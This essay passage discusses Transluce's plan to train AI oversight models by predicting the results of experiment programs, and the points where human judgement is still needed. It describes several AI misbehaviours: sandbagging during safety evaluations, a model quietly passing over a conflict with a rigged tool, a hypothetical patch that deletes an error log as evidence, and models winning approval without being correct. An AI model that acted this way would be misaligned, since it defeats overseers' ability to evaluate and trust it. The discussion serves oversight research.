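One of its examples concerns sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than one can. The program takes a description of a kind of task, such as moderately difficult coding problems, and has a language model write 20 such tasks. The model under study does each task twice, once with a notice that this is a safety evaluation and once without. A judge model rates the skill of every reply from 0 to 10. The program prints whether the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the notice, followed by the description of the tasks.

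This is useful because the oversight model sees the first printed result and has to predict the second. If the first is "True", the oversight model has to name a kind of task on which the model does worse when it thinks it is being evaluated. Ordinary next-token prediction thus becomes a search for the causes of a behaviour. The central hypothesis is that every well-defined oversight question can be written this way.

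Transluce estimates that about 10,000 published papers on the science of machine learning could each supply ten experiments. Running each of the resulting 100,000 programs on 10,000 inputs would produce a billion training examples. Even if a language model misunderstands a paper when it turns an experiment into code, the label is still correct, because it is whatever the code prints when run.

So far this is a plan with milestones and no results, but the argument for it is strong. People can record what a model does without understanding why, so the overseer could learn regularities that no labeller has noticed. It is also hard to find a prompt that makes a coding assistant insert malware but much easier to confirm that it did, so search can produce training examples that a person would never have thought of.

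The plan also needs a prior, as the search for notes about huskies did. If "True" is consistent with many kinds of task, the oversight model will favour those that were common among its training inputs. The procedure for sampling inputs therefore replaces human judgement about what is plausible, and Transluce warns that an unnatural choice of inputs could lead to poor inferences.

A commenter on an earlier Transluce post asked about properties that have no easy check, such as whether a model is cheating in a way that fools expert programmers. A co-founder replied that such properties should break down into simpler, checkable concepts, which a sufficiently capable assistant could recombine. This hope is similar to the one behind amplification and depends on the same assumption that the problem splits cleanly into parts.

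### Where people come back in

A label can accurately report what a program printed and still give the wrong answer to the question someone meant to ask. In the sandbagging example, a model might give shorter and more careful answers during an evaluation, and the judge might rate these as less skilful. The program would then correctly output "True", but this would not mean that the model was sandbagging. Somebody still has to decide whether the program captures the intended idea, what the judge should count as skill, and why the threshold should be 1.5. Transluce describes its judge models as a cheap stand-in for human judgement, which makes them a simple kind of simulated person.

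Some questions cannot be checked against any record. When a rigged tool gave 492 as the answer to a sum, Claude Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions at that point referred to deception. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed that these references appeared only at the answer, not before it, and concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. Their reading is sensible, but another auditor could have disagreed, and no measurement of the model's behaviour could establish which of them was using "deceive" correctly.

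Suppose a trained observer predicts that the coding model's patch will delete the error log whenever the disk is nearly full. The operators can check this by filling a disk. Whether the deletion is routine cleanup or destruction of evidence depends on what the log is for and who relies on it. If the operators want to know whether the log's owner would object, the only ground truth is the owner's answer. They could collect many such answers and train a model to predict them, but they would then be simulating a person again, with the same problems of fidelity.

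The simulated person would have an easier job, however. Neither the owner nor a copy of the owner needs to learn what concepts 14, 88 and 131 mean to have an opinion about a deleted log. If readers trained on facts can translate an internal state into plain statements that someone has tested, an ordinary labeller may be enough for the last step. This works only for consequences that somebody thought to ask about or that an unprompted description mentioned. The owner's verdict is also no more reliable than the statement it rests on, and these methods have the least ground truth for the statements that most need testing, those about what a model intends.

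Transluce's plan also brings people in at this stage. After the oversight model has learned to predict the results of experiments, people would write their own questions and rate how well its programs and explanations capture them. A final round of training would then reward the answers people prefer. The models studied by Wen and colleagues learned to win approval without being right at this step. An overseer trained this way might learn to offer programs that look like good tests of sandbagging without being good tests. The person asking can at least run the program and inspect the results, and Transluce would have a separate group of people rate the final system, though they would still have to recognise a program that measures the wrong thing.
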